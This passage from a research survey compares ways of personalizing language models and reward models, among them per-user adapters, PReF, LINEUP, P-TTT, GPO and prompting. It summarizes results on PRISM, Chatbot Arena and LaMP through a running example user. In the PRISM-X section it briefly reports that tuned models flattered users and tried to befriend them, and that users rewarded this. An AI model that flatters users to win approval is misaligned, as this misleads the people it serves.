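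LatentPersonal, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, introduced, generates much less. All users share the LoRA matrices $A$ and $B$, and an encoder turns a few past interactions into a short vector $z_u$, which goes between them:

$$\Delta W_u = B\,\text{diag}(z_u)\,A$$

Each number in $z_u$ strengthens, weakens or reverses one shared direction of change, so $z_u$ is the only part of Ines's adapter that is specific to her. As in variational preference learning, training penalizes the encoder for recording details that don't improve the predictions. Chen and colleagues report that the method does particularly well with only one past interaction.

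### A few weights on shared reward functions

Reward models can be just as compact. In Personalization via Reward Factorization (PReF), by Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, a user's reward is a weighted sum of shared *base functions*:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_{u,j}\,\phi_j(x,y)$$

One function might score brevity and another the use of sources, though nobody has to label the functions. Training starts from a table of choices, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. It fits a few functions that can be mixed in different proportions to reproduce each user's row. This requires many people to judge the same pairs, which is rare in real datasets. PRISM has no such overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to add simulated judgments.

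Once the functions exist, an ordinary logistic regression on a new user's comparisons gives that user's weights $\lambda_u$. This is still training, but it fits only a few numbers.

PReF also chooses which comparisons to show. Suppose there are two base functions, for brevity and links, and Ines's first ten comparisons all set a short answer with a link against a long one without. Each pair then differs by $d = (1, 1)$. The regression gives both functions a weight of about 1.06, although the data can't show which of the two she cares about. To find such gaps, PReF computes

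$$H = \sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\, d_s d_s^\top + \beta I$$

where $p_s$ is the predicted probability of her choice in comparison $s$ and $\beta$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. With $\beta = 1$, $p_s$ is about 0.89. $H$ then has a value of 2.9 in the direction $(1, 1)$ but only 1 in the direction $(1, -1)$. Uncertainty is proportional to one over the square root, so PReF is 1.7 times as uncertain about a short answer without a link against a long one with a link. It therefore shows her that pair next. In simulations, 15 comparisons chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

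Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF with 28 volunteers, who each made 30 comparisons. PReF learned each volunteer's weights from the first 15. In the other 15, the volunteers chose between GPT-4o's normal answer and a version adapted to their weights, without knowing that the task had changed. They preferred the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. This interval is about twice as wide as it would be if the 420 judgments were independent, so it probably accounts for differences between people.

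This is good evidence that 15 comparisons are enough to improve on a strong model's default answers, especially since the base functions came from simulated users with seven simple attributes, such as length. But the volunteers never saw answers adapted to another person's weights or to the average weights, so part of the 67% may reflect changes that most people would like.

On PRISM prompts, PReF's answers beat unpersonalized ones in 76.7% of comparisons after the user made five choices and in 80.2% after ten. Answers based on PRISM participants' own written instructions won 61.9%. A language model judged these comparisons, so they show that PReF satisfies simulated preferences better than written instructions do.

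The meta reward modeling in *One Adapts to Any*, described in the previous section, uses the same formula with learned starting weights. It needs only two base functions, and adding more didn't noticeably help. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change which response scores higher, so a user's ranking depends only on the direction of their two-number weight vector.

The gains on real people's choices are small. With newer features from a pretrained reward model, meta reward modeling scored 65.3% on PRISM and 69.6% on Reddit summaries with 100 comparisons per seen user, compared with 64.4% and 67.8% for a reward model without user information. With an older version of those features, it scored 64.9% and 68.8%, so roughly half the gain may come from the newer features.

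Its training also gives more weight to users whose choices it predicts badly. On PRISM, accuracy for the lowest-scoring tenth of new users was 37.9%, compared with 37.2% without the extra weight and 36.1% without meta-learning. These figures are below chance partly because each user has few test comparisons, so some users are in the lowest tenth through bad luck. Even so, the method clearly didn't solve the problem of users with unusual tastes.

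### LINEUP: choosing from a shared bank

LINEUP, by Sui and colleagues, applies the idea of shared parts to the language model itself. Its bank holds 32 small adapters of rank 4, trained together on many users' data. When Ines asks a question, LINEUP personalizes the model in three steps:

1. Her history gives each adapter in the bank a score, and the best ones become candidates.
2. Her question adjusts the scores, and LINEUP mixes the top four candidates in proportion to them.
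3. Shared matrices turn a code of eight numbers, fitted to her history in advance, into a small correction to the model's internal vectors.

A shared formula estimates the user's code from her history. A short optimization then adjusts only the code, using examples from that history and a penalty for moving far from the estimate.

The results below are averages of three training runs with Llama 2 7B. The shared base has no user information.

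| Task and measure | Shared base | OPPU | Profile-to-PEFT | Best earlier method | LINEUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film tag, accuracy | 47.0% | 61.9% | 52.1% | 63.2% (PerFit) | 64.5% |
| News category, accuracy | 78.3% | 80.1% | 80.4% | 81.8% (PerFit) | 82.2% |
| Product rating, average error in stars | 0.221 | 0.181 | 0.215 | 0.172 (PerFit) | 0.152 |
| News headline, ROUGE-1 | 0.186 | 0.216 | 0.213 | 0.218 (MTA) | 0.222 |
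| Paper title, ROUGE-1 | 0.477 | 0.535 | 0.518 | 0.537 (MTA) | 0.564 |
| Tweet, ROUGE-1 | 0.520 | 0.564 | 0.548 | 0.564 (OPPU) | 0.594 |

LINEUP has the best average on every task, though its lead on news categories is smaller than the variation between its own runs. Most of the tasks have only about 100 test users, and repeating the training doesn't show how much the results would change with different users.

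Profile-to-PEFT did worse than OPPU on five of the six tasks, but in its own paper it beat OPPU on average. The papers used different language models and test users, which may explain the difference. On product ratings, however, OPPU made smaller errors than Profile-to-PEFT in both papers. Users in that task had the longest histories in the original OPPU experiments, and a summary with two retrieved items may leave out too much of a long history.

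LINEUP also needs little history. With one past article per user, it classified 80.6% of news stories correctly, already achieving more than half of its gain over the shared base.

Removing parts of LINEUP shows where its gains come from:

| Version | Film tag, accuracy | Paper title, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full LINEUP | 64.5% | 0.564 |
| Code estimated from the history but not refined | 63.9% | 0.555 |
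| No code | 63.4% | 0.549 |
| No code, and the question doesn't affect the mixture | 58.5% | 0.523 |
| No code, with random candidates from the bank | 49.7% | 0.492 |

The choice from the bank matters most, and it has to be based on the user's history. But LINEUP represents a history very crudely, by averaging its word vectors. That average mainly records which words occur. For film tags, these include the user's earlier tags, which are obviously useful. For Ines, the average might show that she writes about VAT but not that she prefers short answers. LINEUP's experiments don't include comparisons between answers.

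### Writing comparisons into the weights

*Test-time training* changes some of a model's weights while it reads an input. Wang and colleagues apply it to reward models in Preference-Aligned Test-Time Training (P-TTT). P-TTT is meant to address the label-reversal problem described earlier, in which models with past comparisons in the prompt seldom changed their predictions when the labels were reversed. In P-TTT, the label sets the direction of the weight change, so the model doesn't have to work out what the label means.

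The method adapts one existing weight matrix $W$ in every sixth layer. In such a layer, the model computes an internal vector $k$ and multiplies it by $W$. After the last word of a response, $k$ reflects the whole response and its prompt. Let $k^+$ be this vector for the answer Ines preferred and $k^-$ for the one she rejected. Let $v$ be a vector derived from the weights that turn the model's output into a score, so that moving along $v$ should raise the score. P-TTT reduces the loss

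$$L(W) = v^\top W k^- - v^\top W k^+$$

which is low when the preferred answer points further along $v$ than the rejected one. The gradient with respect to $W$ is $-v(k^+ - k^-)^\top$, so one step of size $\eta$ for comparison $i$ gives

$$W_i = W_{i-1} + \eta\, v\,(k_i^+ - k_i^-)^\top$$

The formula gives the update directly, without a separate pass back through the model. After $m$ comparisons, the steps add up to

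$$W_u = W_0 + \eta\, v\, s^\top, \qquad s = \sum_{i=1}^{m} (k_i^+ - k_i^-)$$

All users share $v$, so the only personal part of each adapted layer is the vector $s$, the sum of the differences between what Ines chose and what she rejected.

Now take two new answers, $A$ and $B$. To keep the algebra simple, suppose that only one layer adapts and that its output goes straight to the scoring weights $v_r$. Write $M$ for the margin, the score of $A$ minus the score of $B$. Ines's history changes it by

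$$M(W_u) - M(W_0) = v_r^\top (W_u - W_0)(k_A - k_B) = \eta\,(v_r^\top v)\; s^\top (k_A - k_B)$$

When $v_r^\top v$ is positive, $A$ gains if it differs from $B$ in the same way as her preferred answers differ from her rejected ones. Reversing every label swaps $k_i^+$ and $k_i^-$ in each comparison, so every difference changes sign and $s$ becomes $-s$. The other terms stay the same, so the change in the margin has the same size and the opposite sign.

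The prediction itself may not reverse, because $M(W_0)$ stays the same. Suppose the shared weights put the short answer ahead by 0.2 and Ines's history adds 0.5, for a margin of 0.7. With reversed labels, the margin is $0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3$, so the long answer wins. If the shared weights had put the short answer ahead by 0.8, it would still win by 0.3. This is one reason reversing labels changed only 77.81% of P-TTT's correct predictions. The actual model also adapts several layers, and the experiment didn't always reverse every label.

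The update helps only if the rest of the model produces suitable vectors, so Wang and colleagues trained the whole reward model on many examples in which it adapted to four comparisons and then predicted another. The table shows its accuracy with two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, in that order. The first two datasets contain two and four kinds of simulated user. PersonalLLM creates its users' preferences by mixing ten existing reward models.

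| Method | Two kinds of user | Four kinds of user | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model without user information | 49.9%, 49.9% | 58.4%, 58.5% | 48.8%, 50.0% |
| Past comparisons in the prompt | 53.3%, 51.9% | 60.5%, 60.1% | 51.1%, 56.0% |
| Group Preference Optimization | 50.5%, 50.8% | 55.4%, 56.6% | 50.3%, 50.1% |
| Variational preference learning | 50.2%, 50.2% | 57.7%, 58.6% | 50.1%, 50.0% |
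| Meta reward modeling | 69.6%, 70.7% | 59.4%, 62.3% | 58.2%, 57.4% |
| P-TTT | 75.4%, 74.5% | 64.0%, 64.6% | 61.3%, 62.5% |

P-TTT and meta reward modeling are the only methods here in which the label determines how the weights change. They were also the only ones clearly better than chance on the dataset with two kinds of user. When Wang and colleagues replaced P-TTT's loss with one for predicting text, accuracy on that dataset fell from 75.4% to 50.1%. With the original loss, adding the comparisons back to the prompt raised accuracy only to 75.8%, so the weights had already captured what the model could use from them.

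These results may not carry over to a real assistant. As in the label-reversal experiment, the models are very small. In the first two datasets, the test users are of the same kinds as the training users. All the histories come from a pool of only 100 comparisons per dataset, whereas Ines's history would concern her own questions. The other methods' low scores may partly reflect how Wang and colleagues trained them, since variational preference learning did much better in its original tests.

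P-TTT took 2.4 to 4.7 seconds to score 32 samples. That was 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as reading the comparisons in the prompt, and 6 to 10 times as fast as three steps of ordinary training on them. But Wang and colleagues repeated the ordinary training for every test question, even for the same user. A service that trained Ines's weights once and stored them would avoid most of that delay.

### How much of a personal adapter is personal

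Thirty-two shared directions contained 54% to 68% of the changes in other users' OPPU adapters, which seems to suggest that most of a personal adapter isn't specific to its user.

Sui and colleagues also shuffled the training examples among invented users, each with as many examples as a real one, and trained an adapter for each, so that no adapter reflected one person's taste. Directions taken from these adapters still contained 38% to 54% of the changes in real users' adapters. Keeping each person's examples together added only 14 to 21 percentage points. Much of what the adapters have in common therefore seems to come from training on the same kind of task, and OPPU stores this shared part again for every user.

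The shared 54% to 68% can still include personal differences, since users' weights can move differently along the same direction. Some of the remainder is probably noise from training on little data. The percentages describe where the changes lie, not how much each part improves the answers.

On film tags, LINEUP's full system was 17.5 points more accurate than the shared base. The mixture chosen from the bank provided 16.4 of those points, the estimated code 0.5 and the refinement of the code 0.6. Only the refinement fits any parameters to the individual, and on paper titles it provided about a tenth of the gain. Nearly all the benefit on these tasks therefore came from weights trained on other people. The user's history was still essential, since choosing candidates from the bank at random removed most of the gain.

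The best adapter for a user also depends on the current question. Sui and colleagues measured how much strengthening each of eight shared directions would help a user's adapter on different questions. The pattern was more alike within one user's questions than between users, but differences between questions from the same user still accounted for 83% of the variation on film tags and 61% on news categories. An adapter that stays the same for every question can't adjust to those differences.

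Eight numbers can also be too few to hold everything useful in a history. In another test, Sui and colleagues computed, for each past example, the change to the model's internal vectors that would improve its prediction. They then checked how well the average of these changes worked on new questions from the same user. Restricting the average to eight shared dimensions kept only 29% to 35% of the benefit, and 16 dimensions kept about 42%. Still, longer codes did not consistently improve LINEUP, perhaps because they are harder to fit from a limited history.

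Shared parts should work worst for people unlike anyone in the training data. If nobody in that data disliked long answers, there may be no mixture of the shared parts that produces the short ones Ines wants. Augenstein and colleagues expect that only training on such a person's own data would help much. The test of Profile-to-PEFT with unusual users supports this only in part. On product ratings, OPPU's average error was 0.198 stars, compared with 0.258 for generated adapters. But on classification, OPPU was right 52.8% of the time, compared with 53.6% for a shared adapter and 58.1% for generated adapters. An unusual user therefore also needs enough history for separate training to be worthwhile, and product raters tend to have the most.

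## What the direct comparisons found

Researchers who introduce a method also decide how carefully to train the methods they compare it with, so their comparisons tend to favor the new method. A developer can learn more from studies that run several existing methods on the same data. Only a few such studies exist, and their main results conflict. In one, separate training for each user far outperformed prompting. In another, retrieval raised scores by about 15% and separate training by about 1%. In a third, a non-personalized reward model beat nearly every personalized method.

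### Eight methods for predicting choices

Dong and colleagues tested eight ways of predicting which of two responses a user would prefer. The users were eight simulated people in Personal-LLM, six simulated people in P-SOUPS and five real annotators of Reddit summaries. Most of the methods used Llama 2 7B. The table shows accuracy with the smallest training set (1,000 comparisons) and the largest (35,000 to 100,000). The method in the last row applies P-DPO's personal vectors to a reward model.

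| Method | Personal-LLM | Reddit summaries | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 62% | 65% | 51% |
| Three retrieved comparisons in the prompt | 50% → 51% | 48% → 49% | 50% → 48% |
| One reward model trained on pooled data | 68% → 74% | 59% → 64% | 50% → 49% |
| The same, with the user's ID in the input | 71% → 72% | 59% → 61% | 51% → 50% |
| Variational preference learning | 68% → 74% | 60% → 64% | 57% → 62% |
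| Group Preference Optimization | 72% → 81% | 50% → 59% | 49% → 51% |
| A separate reward model for each user | 74% → 86% | 56% → 62% | 74% → 80% |
| Shared reward model with personal vectors | 74% → 88% | 57% → 68% | 55% → 86% |

Separate training worked very well where users disagreed. On P-SOUPS, users' opposed tastes cancel out in the pooled data, so the pooled model did no better than chance, while separate models reached 80%. The Reddit annotators mostly agreed with one another, and the separate models did slightly worse than the pooled one. The best method on Reddit was only 3 points ahead of an existing reward model with no further training.

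Other people's data also helped, but only when there was a lot of it. With the largest training sets, the shared model with personal vectors beat separate models for each user by 2 to 6 points. With only 1,000 comparisons on P-SOUPS, the shared model scored 55%, while the separate models scored 74%. A shared model first has to learn that its users want opposite things, which isn't necessary when each user has a separate model.

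Even 1,000 comparisons is a long history for one user. The paper's figures suggest that the counts are per user, so the smallest training set was probably five times as large as Ines's. The main experiment therefore can't show how well separate training works with 200 comparisons, let alone 22.

The averages also don't show how much the methods differ for the Personal-LLM user who usually disagrees with the majority. The pooled model predicted this user's choices with 35% accuracy, the model with personal vectors with 57%, the user's own model with 71% and GPO with 81%. But GPO's accuracy was below 50% for two other users. Variational preference learning had exactly the same accuracy as the pooled model for all eight users, so it probably learned to ignore the user vector, though the identical results could also be a copying error.

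The prompting result is weak evidence about prompting today. The model, Llama 2 7B, is a small one from 2023, and it read only three past comparisons, chosen because their questions resembled the new one. On Personal-LLM it scored 50%, while an existing reward model with no user information scored 62%. The prompted model evidently couldn't tell which answers people in general would like, so it had little chance of working out what one person liked. Dong and colleagues also attribute the result to the limits of a model that size.

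### New users with 30 to 300 comparisons

A new user has no reward model yet. Dong and colleagues gave four methods 30, 100 or 300 comparisons from new Personal-LLM users:

| Method | 30 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model, unchanged | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Reward model of the most similar existing user | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Pooled model, trained further on the new user | 71% | 73% | 72% |
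| Group Preference Optimization | 83% | 85% | 85% |

With 100 comparisons, GPO matched the 85% average of separate models trained on the full data. This is GPO's strongest result in any comparison by other researchers, and the range it covers includes Ines's 200 comparisons. Further training made the pooled model slightly worse.

However, the further training made only one pass over the new user's comparisons, which means only a few updates when there are 30 comparisons. In the main experiment, Dong and colleagues had tried up to 100 passes on small training sets. The result is therefore stronger evidence against very light training than against per-user weights in general.

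Personal-LLM also suits GPO unusually well. Its simulated users are built from existing reward models, so a new user's preferences can be a blend of preferences GPO has already learned. Dong and colleagues didn't test new users on P-SOUPS, where GPO performed at chance even for users seen in training.

### Losses in safety and reasoning

Training a reward model on one person's choices can damage its other abilities. Dong and colleagues took a reward model already good at judging safety and reasoning, trained it further, and tested it on RewardBench. This benchmark contains pairs of responses in which one is agreed to be better, such as a correct solution and a faulty one.

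| Reward model | Safety after Personal-LLM | Reasoning after Personal-LLM | Safety after P-SOUPS | Reasoning after P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 92% | 84% | 92% | 84% |
| Separate model for each user | 88% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| Pooled model | 83% | 75% | 70% | 58% |

Separate training on P-SOUPS lowered safety scores by 10 points and reasoning scores by 7, while separate training on Reddit summaries lowered neither. The paper calls such losses a "personalization tax" and reports that they reach up to 20%, but the pooled model's scores fell more than the separate models' did on both simulated datasets. The losses seem to come from further training on narrow or contradictory preferences, whether from one user or many. Pooling P-SOUPS is an extreme case because its labels contradict each other, so the model is in effect training on noise.

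These scores are for reward models, not written answers. Such a model would sometimes reward an unsafe or wrong answer if a developer used it to train Ines's assistant, but Dong and colleagues didn't train a policy with one.

### Retrieval and adapters on seven text tasks

Salemi and Zamani (2025), in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, tested the two approaches on seven LaMP tasks. Six also appear in the OPPU experiments, and the seventh is writing email subject lines. They used Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model. For retrieval, they put four of the user's past items in the prompt. For per-user weights, they trained 37,560 LoRA adapters, each on only one person's data to prevent information from leaking between users.

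Retrieval improved on the unpersonalized model by an average of 14.92% across the seven tasks, and adapters improved on it by 1.07%. Using both gave an average gain of 15.98% and beat retrieval alone on four tasks. These are relative gains, so 1.07% on an accuracy of 50% would be about half a percentage point.

The best-performing system in the OPPU comparison combined an adapter with a prompt, so that result doesn't necessarily contradict this one. The next table shows the adapter and the prompt separately on the six shared tasks. It gives each method's relative gain over the same model without user information, calculated from the published scores. For ratings, the gain is the reduction in average error.

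| Task | History, Salemi and Zamani | Retrieval | Adapter | History, OPPU | Best prompt | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | 84 items | 34% | 1% | 318 items | 15% | 4% |
| Film tag | 87 | 20% | 0% | 56 | 30% | 26% |
| Product rating | 185 | 14% | 2% | 960 | 4% | 20% |
| News headline | 205 | 15% | 1% | 270 | 6% | 3% |
| Paper title | 88 | 1% | 0% | 443 | 8% | 9% |
| Tweet | 16 | 3% | 0% | 121 | 9% | 2% |

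Across the studies, past items in the prompt usually help more than an adapter alone, but the results conflict on whether an adapter helps noticeably at all.

History length is part of the explanation. OPPU's test users had unusually long histories, and its adapters had their clearest lead over prompts on product ratings, where the histories were longest. Salemi and Zamani plotted whether personalization helped or hurt each user against the number of items in that user's history. On five of the seven tasks, adapters were more likely to help users with longer histories. Over all tasks, retrieval was less likely to help these users, perhaps because the right four items are harder to find in a larger collection. The plots don't show how large the gains were, so a developer can't use them to find the history length at which an adapter overtakes retrieval.

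Paper titles were an exception. Salemi and Zamani suggest that researchers with long publication lists are often senior co-authors who didn't write the papers. Of 18 users whose results got worse, 17 were not the main author of most papers in their history. Ines would have a similar problem if her business partner had written half the letters in her files.

But history length can't explain the different results on film tagging. The OPPU experiments used shorter histories on average for that task, yet adapters raised accuracy by a quarter, compared with almost nothing in the other study. The model's training before personalization probably matters more. Tan and colleagues first trained a shared model on other people's data for the same task. Salemi and Zamani ruled this out for privacy, so each adapter had to learn both the task and the person's taste from one history.

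On the citation task, which required choosing between two papers, the unpersonalized Flan-T5 was right 50.2% of the time, about the same as chance. Users' histories contained no examples of that choice, so the adapters were trained to write abstracts from titles instead. Unsurprisingly, this didn't help. The tweet adapters were trained to complete tweets but tested on paraphrasing them.

Salemi and Zamani suggest that adapters may also have added little because Flan-T5 had probably seen most of the public datasets during its original training. Adapters gained most on the private email dataset, 2.4% on word overlap, while retrieval gained 29% on the same emails. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because adapters gained nearly as much on product ratings, which are public.

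The retrieval figures also depend on how good the retriever is. The best results came from a selector, from the researchers' earlier work, that picks a search method for each request. With plain word matching, the average gain on the main measures falls to about 9%. On product ratings, the average error with word matching is 0.298 stars, almost the same as the adapters' 0.301. In the rerun by Sui and colleagues, where the prompt held a single retrieved item, adapters usually did better. A developer can therefore make either method come out ahead by changing the quality of the prompt.

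### Predicting real people's choices

LaMP contains texts and ratings, but no comparisons between an assistant's answers. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* tested several methods on real comparisons, from 131 users of Chatbot Arena and 723 participants in PRISM. These are the accuracies with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters:

| Method | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
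|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without user information | 53.7% | 56.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Prompt with demographics | – | – | 54.1% | 53.9% |
| Prompt with notes, imitating ChatGPT's memory | 58.1% | 57.6% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| Prompt with SynthesizeMe's persona and examples | 61.6% | 62.0% | 55.2% | 57.0% |
| Group Preference Optimization | 56.7% | 58.1% | 56.5% | 55.7% |
| Variational preference learning | 54.9% | – | 58.2% | – |
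| Pooled reward model, no user information | 68.3% | 71.5% | 64.3% | 63.5% |
| Pooled reward model with SynthesizeMe's persona and examples | 69.7% | 72.2% | 62.7% | 63.4% |

The 95% intervals are about ±4 to 6 points on Chatbot Arena and ±1 to 2 points on PRISM. Most differences between the personalized methods on Chatbot Arena are therefore too small to distinguish from chance, but the pooled model's lead is large enough to distinguish. Adding SynthesizeMe's prompts to the pooled model made no reliable difference.

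The pooled model had the advantage of training on the unfiltered data, tens of thousands of comparisons that included the test users' own earlier choices, though without their names. GPO learns how tastes vary between people, but it trained only on the filtered training users. On Chatbot Arena there were just 23 of them, too few to learn much about that variation.

The filtering also made the test hard for prompted models. The researchers had five language models judge each pair of answers and removed the pairs on which all five agreed, to keep only questions of taste. By design, this left cases where a language model's general judgment is unreliable. A prompted model would score higher on Ines's everyday comparisons, where one answer is often plainly better.

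With the 70-billion-parameter model on Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose by about 0.8 points for each additional comparison in a user's history, from 2 to 15 comparisons. The benchmark has too few users with longer histories to show where the improvement stops.

Stronger models did better, but most of the improvement didn't come from the user's history. On Chatbot Arena, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.1% with no user information and 66.4% with SynthesizeMe's prompt. On PRISM, it scored 56.5% without the prompt and 57.8% with it. The researchers suspect that Google had tuned the model on the public Arena data, which would explain the Arena scores.

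Zhang and colleagues reran many of these methods when they tested P-GenRM and found the same ranking. With 70 billion parameters, P-GenRM scored 73.4% on Chatbot Arena and 66.2% on PRISM, compared with 71.1% and 63.4% for the pooled model. An ordinary prompt that included the user's history scored 58.7% and 57.1%. Training a model specifically to read a history can therefore produce a small gain over a strong baseline.

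In a separate test on a sample of PRISM, o3 predicted 62.4% of choices correctly with no user information, 63.3% with demographics, 64.0% with an inferred persona and 64.2% with the user's own written instructions for an assistant. It reached 66.2% with the instructions, the persona and the weights that the user gave to qualities such as factuality. Asking Ines what she wants therefore helps about as much as inferring a persona, and the two can be combined.

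Neither study trained separate weights for each user, so their results show how hard the pooled baseline is to beat but not which approach to personalization is better.

### How GPO fared in other hands

Other researchers have now tested GPO enough times to show a pattern. For each test, the table compares GPO with a pooled reward model, using the largest training set where there were several.

| Test | Preferences | GPO | Pooled model |
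|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, Personal-LLM, new users | Simulated | 85% | 74% |
| Dong and colleagues, Personal-LLM, seen users | Simulated | 81% | 74% |
| Dong and colleagues, P-SOUPS | Simulated | 51% | 49% |
| Dong and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Real | 59% | 64% |
| SynthesizeMe, Chatbot Arena, 8B | Real | 56.7% | 68.3% |
| SynthesizeMe, PRISM, 8B | Real | 56.5% | 64.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Chatbot Arena, 8B | Real | 57.9% | 67.2% |
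| Zhang and colleagues, PRISM, 8B | Real | 57.3% | 63.3% |
| *Personalized RewardBench*, 8B | Constructed | 65.3% | 59.2% |
| *Personalized RewardBench*, 3B | Constructed | 66.1% | 70.4% |

GPO lost every test on real people's choices between written answers, and its frozen language model is one likely reason. Training a pooled reward model adjusts the language model itself to better tell good answers from bad. GPO trains only the small transformer, whose inputs are averaged vectors that were not designed for judging answers. This mattered less in GPO's original experiments, which used short, shared survey options.

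The number of users matters too. The P-SOUPS test had only six users, with opposed tastes, so GPO had hardly any common pattern to learn. GPO succeeded on Personal-LLM with only eight users, probably because their simulated tastes are so regular.

### Current models on personal criteria

*Personalized RewardBench*, released in April 2026, includes more recent models. Each of its 2,830 cases starts with a real person's question and a list of criteria based on what that person needed. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the criteria and one that avoided them. Human raters gave the two answers about 4.9 and 1.5 out of 5 for meeting the criteria, but about 4.9 and 4.4 for helpfulness.

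Without any information about the user, Gemini 3 Flash chose the right answer in 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the subject, compared with 67% to 74% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 65% to 71% for GPT-5.1. With the user's criteria in its prompt, Gemini was right 98% to 99% of the time. Current models can thus apply a user's criteria almost perfectly when given them, and the remaining difficulty is inferring them from the user's history. Gemini may have an advantage in this test because it also wrote the answers.

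The test of GPO wasn't fair. The benchmark has one question per user, so GPO had no scored examples to use and got a short persona instead. The persona raised its average accuracy by 1 point with the 8-billion-parameter model and by 2 points with the smaller one. GPO lost to the pooled model at the smaller size and beat it at the larger, mainly because the pooled model did 11 points worse there. That drop suggests unstable training, so neither result is strong evidence.

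High accuracy on this benchmark also didn't guarantee better answers. The researchers had six reward models each pick the best of 16 drafts by a small language model, then checked the picks against the user's criteria. The least accurate reward model made the second-best picks. The rank correlation between accuracy and the quality of the picks was 0.26, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. For the Chatbot Arena and PRISM tests, it was 0.09. Developers who plan to use a reward model to choose answers or train a language model should test it on that task.

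### The test with returning users

Only *PRISM-X* compared prompting with learned personal parameters in live conversations judged by the users themselves. Kirk and colleagues gave the prompted model either the participant's demographics alone or the demographics plus a profile that GPT-4o wrote from the participant's stated wishes, past conversations and ratings. The stated wishes were two years old, but 92% of participants agreed that they still applied. The prompted model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama for half the participants and a 70-billion-parameter Llama for the rest. The other three models all had 8 billion parameters.

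| Model | Favorite after the first response | Rating compared with off-the-shelf model | Average length of first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned with personal vectors | 31.8% | +5.8 points | 355 characters |
| Tuned on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 points | 355 characters |
| Off-the-shelf | 22.0% | – | 306 characters |
| User information in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 points | 262 characters |

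Putting user information in the prompt made the answers less popular than answers without personalization. Most of the drop seems to come from the demographics. Conversations with the demographic version averaged 52 out of 100. Those with the written profile averaged 59, and the off-the-shelf model must have scored about the same as that.

Length also affected which responses participants chose. Each additional 100 characters in the first response multiplied its odds of being chosen by about 1.6, and user information made responses shorter. After adjusting for length, Kirk and colleagues no longer found a significant penalty for prompting in people's choices and rankings. The model with personal vectors still had an advantage over the off-the-shelf model.

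Of that 5.8-point advantage, 4.3 points also appeared in the model tuned on everyone's preferences, which leaves only 1.5 for the personal vectors. This difference was statistically significant for ratings but not for which model people ranked first. Both tuned models also flattered users more and tried harder to befriend them, and participants rewarded both traits. Part of the gain may therefore come from behavior that Ines wouldn't want over a longer period.

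The tuned models had learned from thousands of PRISM conversations and the prompted model hadn't, so the study compares prompting to the combination of personal vectors and a large amount of shared training. It didn't test a model tuned on pooled preferences that also has the user's profile in its prompt, a condition that matters to developers. The prompts also contained no labelled comparisons, the form of history that helped most in the SynthesizeMe tests.

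### Why the results conflict

The biggest reason the results conflict is that only some methods could learn from other people's data. A method with access to that data usually beat one without it, whether it worked through the prompt or through training. The pooled model beat prompts and GPO on Chatbot Arena, and the tuned models beat prompting in *PRISM-X*. Separate models on P-SOUPS are the main exception, because other people's choices there were useless as a guide.

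Prompting and per-user training performed similarly when both started from the same shared training, as in the tests of OPPU and Profile-to-PEFT. Augenstein and colleagues also gave both approaches a shared start, but which one did better depended on the measure.

How much users disagree explains much of the remaining difference in results. When simulated users have opposed tastes, any working method of personalization looks essential. Real people agreed often enough that per-user training, or a history in the prompt that the model used well, added only a few points. Before building any personalization, a developer can estimate how much users disagree by checking how often one model trained on all users' data already predicts each user's choices.

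The prompts in these studies were also weak by today's standards. Dong and colleagues used three examples, and Salemi and Zamani used four, with models from 2022 and 2023. Flan-T5 accepted only 512 tokens of input, which is shorter than one of Ines's comparisons. Her whole history fits in a current model's prompt, which should favor prompting. Better base models might improve adapters as well, but outside researchers can't freely train the strongest ones. There appears to be no published comparison of per-user weights with a long prompt on a current frontier model.

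Ines's case is one of the gaps in the evidence. She has 200 real comparisons, more than almost anyone in PRISM or Chatbot Arena, but far fewer than the users with separate reward models in the study by Dong and colleagues. The closest evidence is GPO's success with 100 to 300 comparisons, but its users were simulated.

| History per user | User | Task | Model | Preferences | What led | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
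| 4 emails | New | Writing emails | 7B, against GPT-4 | Real | Per-user weights | Shaikh and colleagues |
| 8 texts | New | Writing reviews | 1B | Real texts, automatic scores | Per-user weights on shared words, prompt on probability of the user's text | Augenstein and colleagues |
| Median of 7 or 22 comparisons | New | Predicting choices | 8B and 70B | Real | Model trained to read the history, narrowly ahead of pooled model; per-user weights not tested | Zhang and colleagues |
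| About 46 ratings | Seen | Live conversation | 8B, some prompts 70B | Real | Personal vectors, barely ahead of pooled model | Kirk and colleagues |
| 30 to 300 comparisons | New | Predicting choices | 7B | Simulated | GPO | Dong and colleagues |
| 1,000 comparisons | Seen | Predicting choices, opposed tastes | 7B | Simulated | Separate model per user | Dong and colleagues |
| 35,000 comparisons | Seen | Choosing summaries | 7B | Real | Personal vectors, 4 points ahead of pooled model | Dong and colleagues |
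| 16 to 205 items on average | Own data only | Seven text tasks | 11B | Real texts and ratings | Retrieval; adding an adapter helped slightly | Salemi and Zamani |
| 56 to 960 items on average | New | Seven text tasks | 7B | Real texts and ratings | Prompt on five tasks, adapter on two; both together on all seven | Tan and colleagues |
| 100 to 1,000 comparisons | Either | Choosing or writing answers | Any | Real | None found | – |
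| Any length | Either | Per-user weights against a long prompt | Current frontier model | Real | None found | – |

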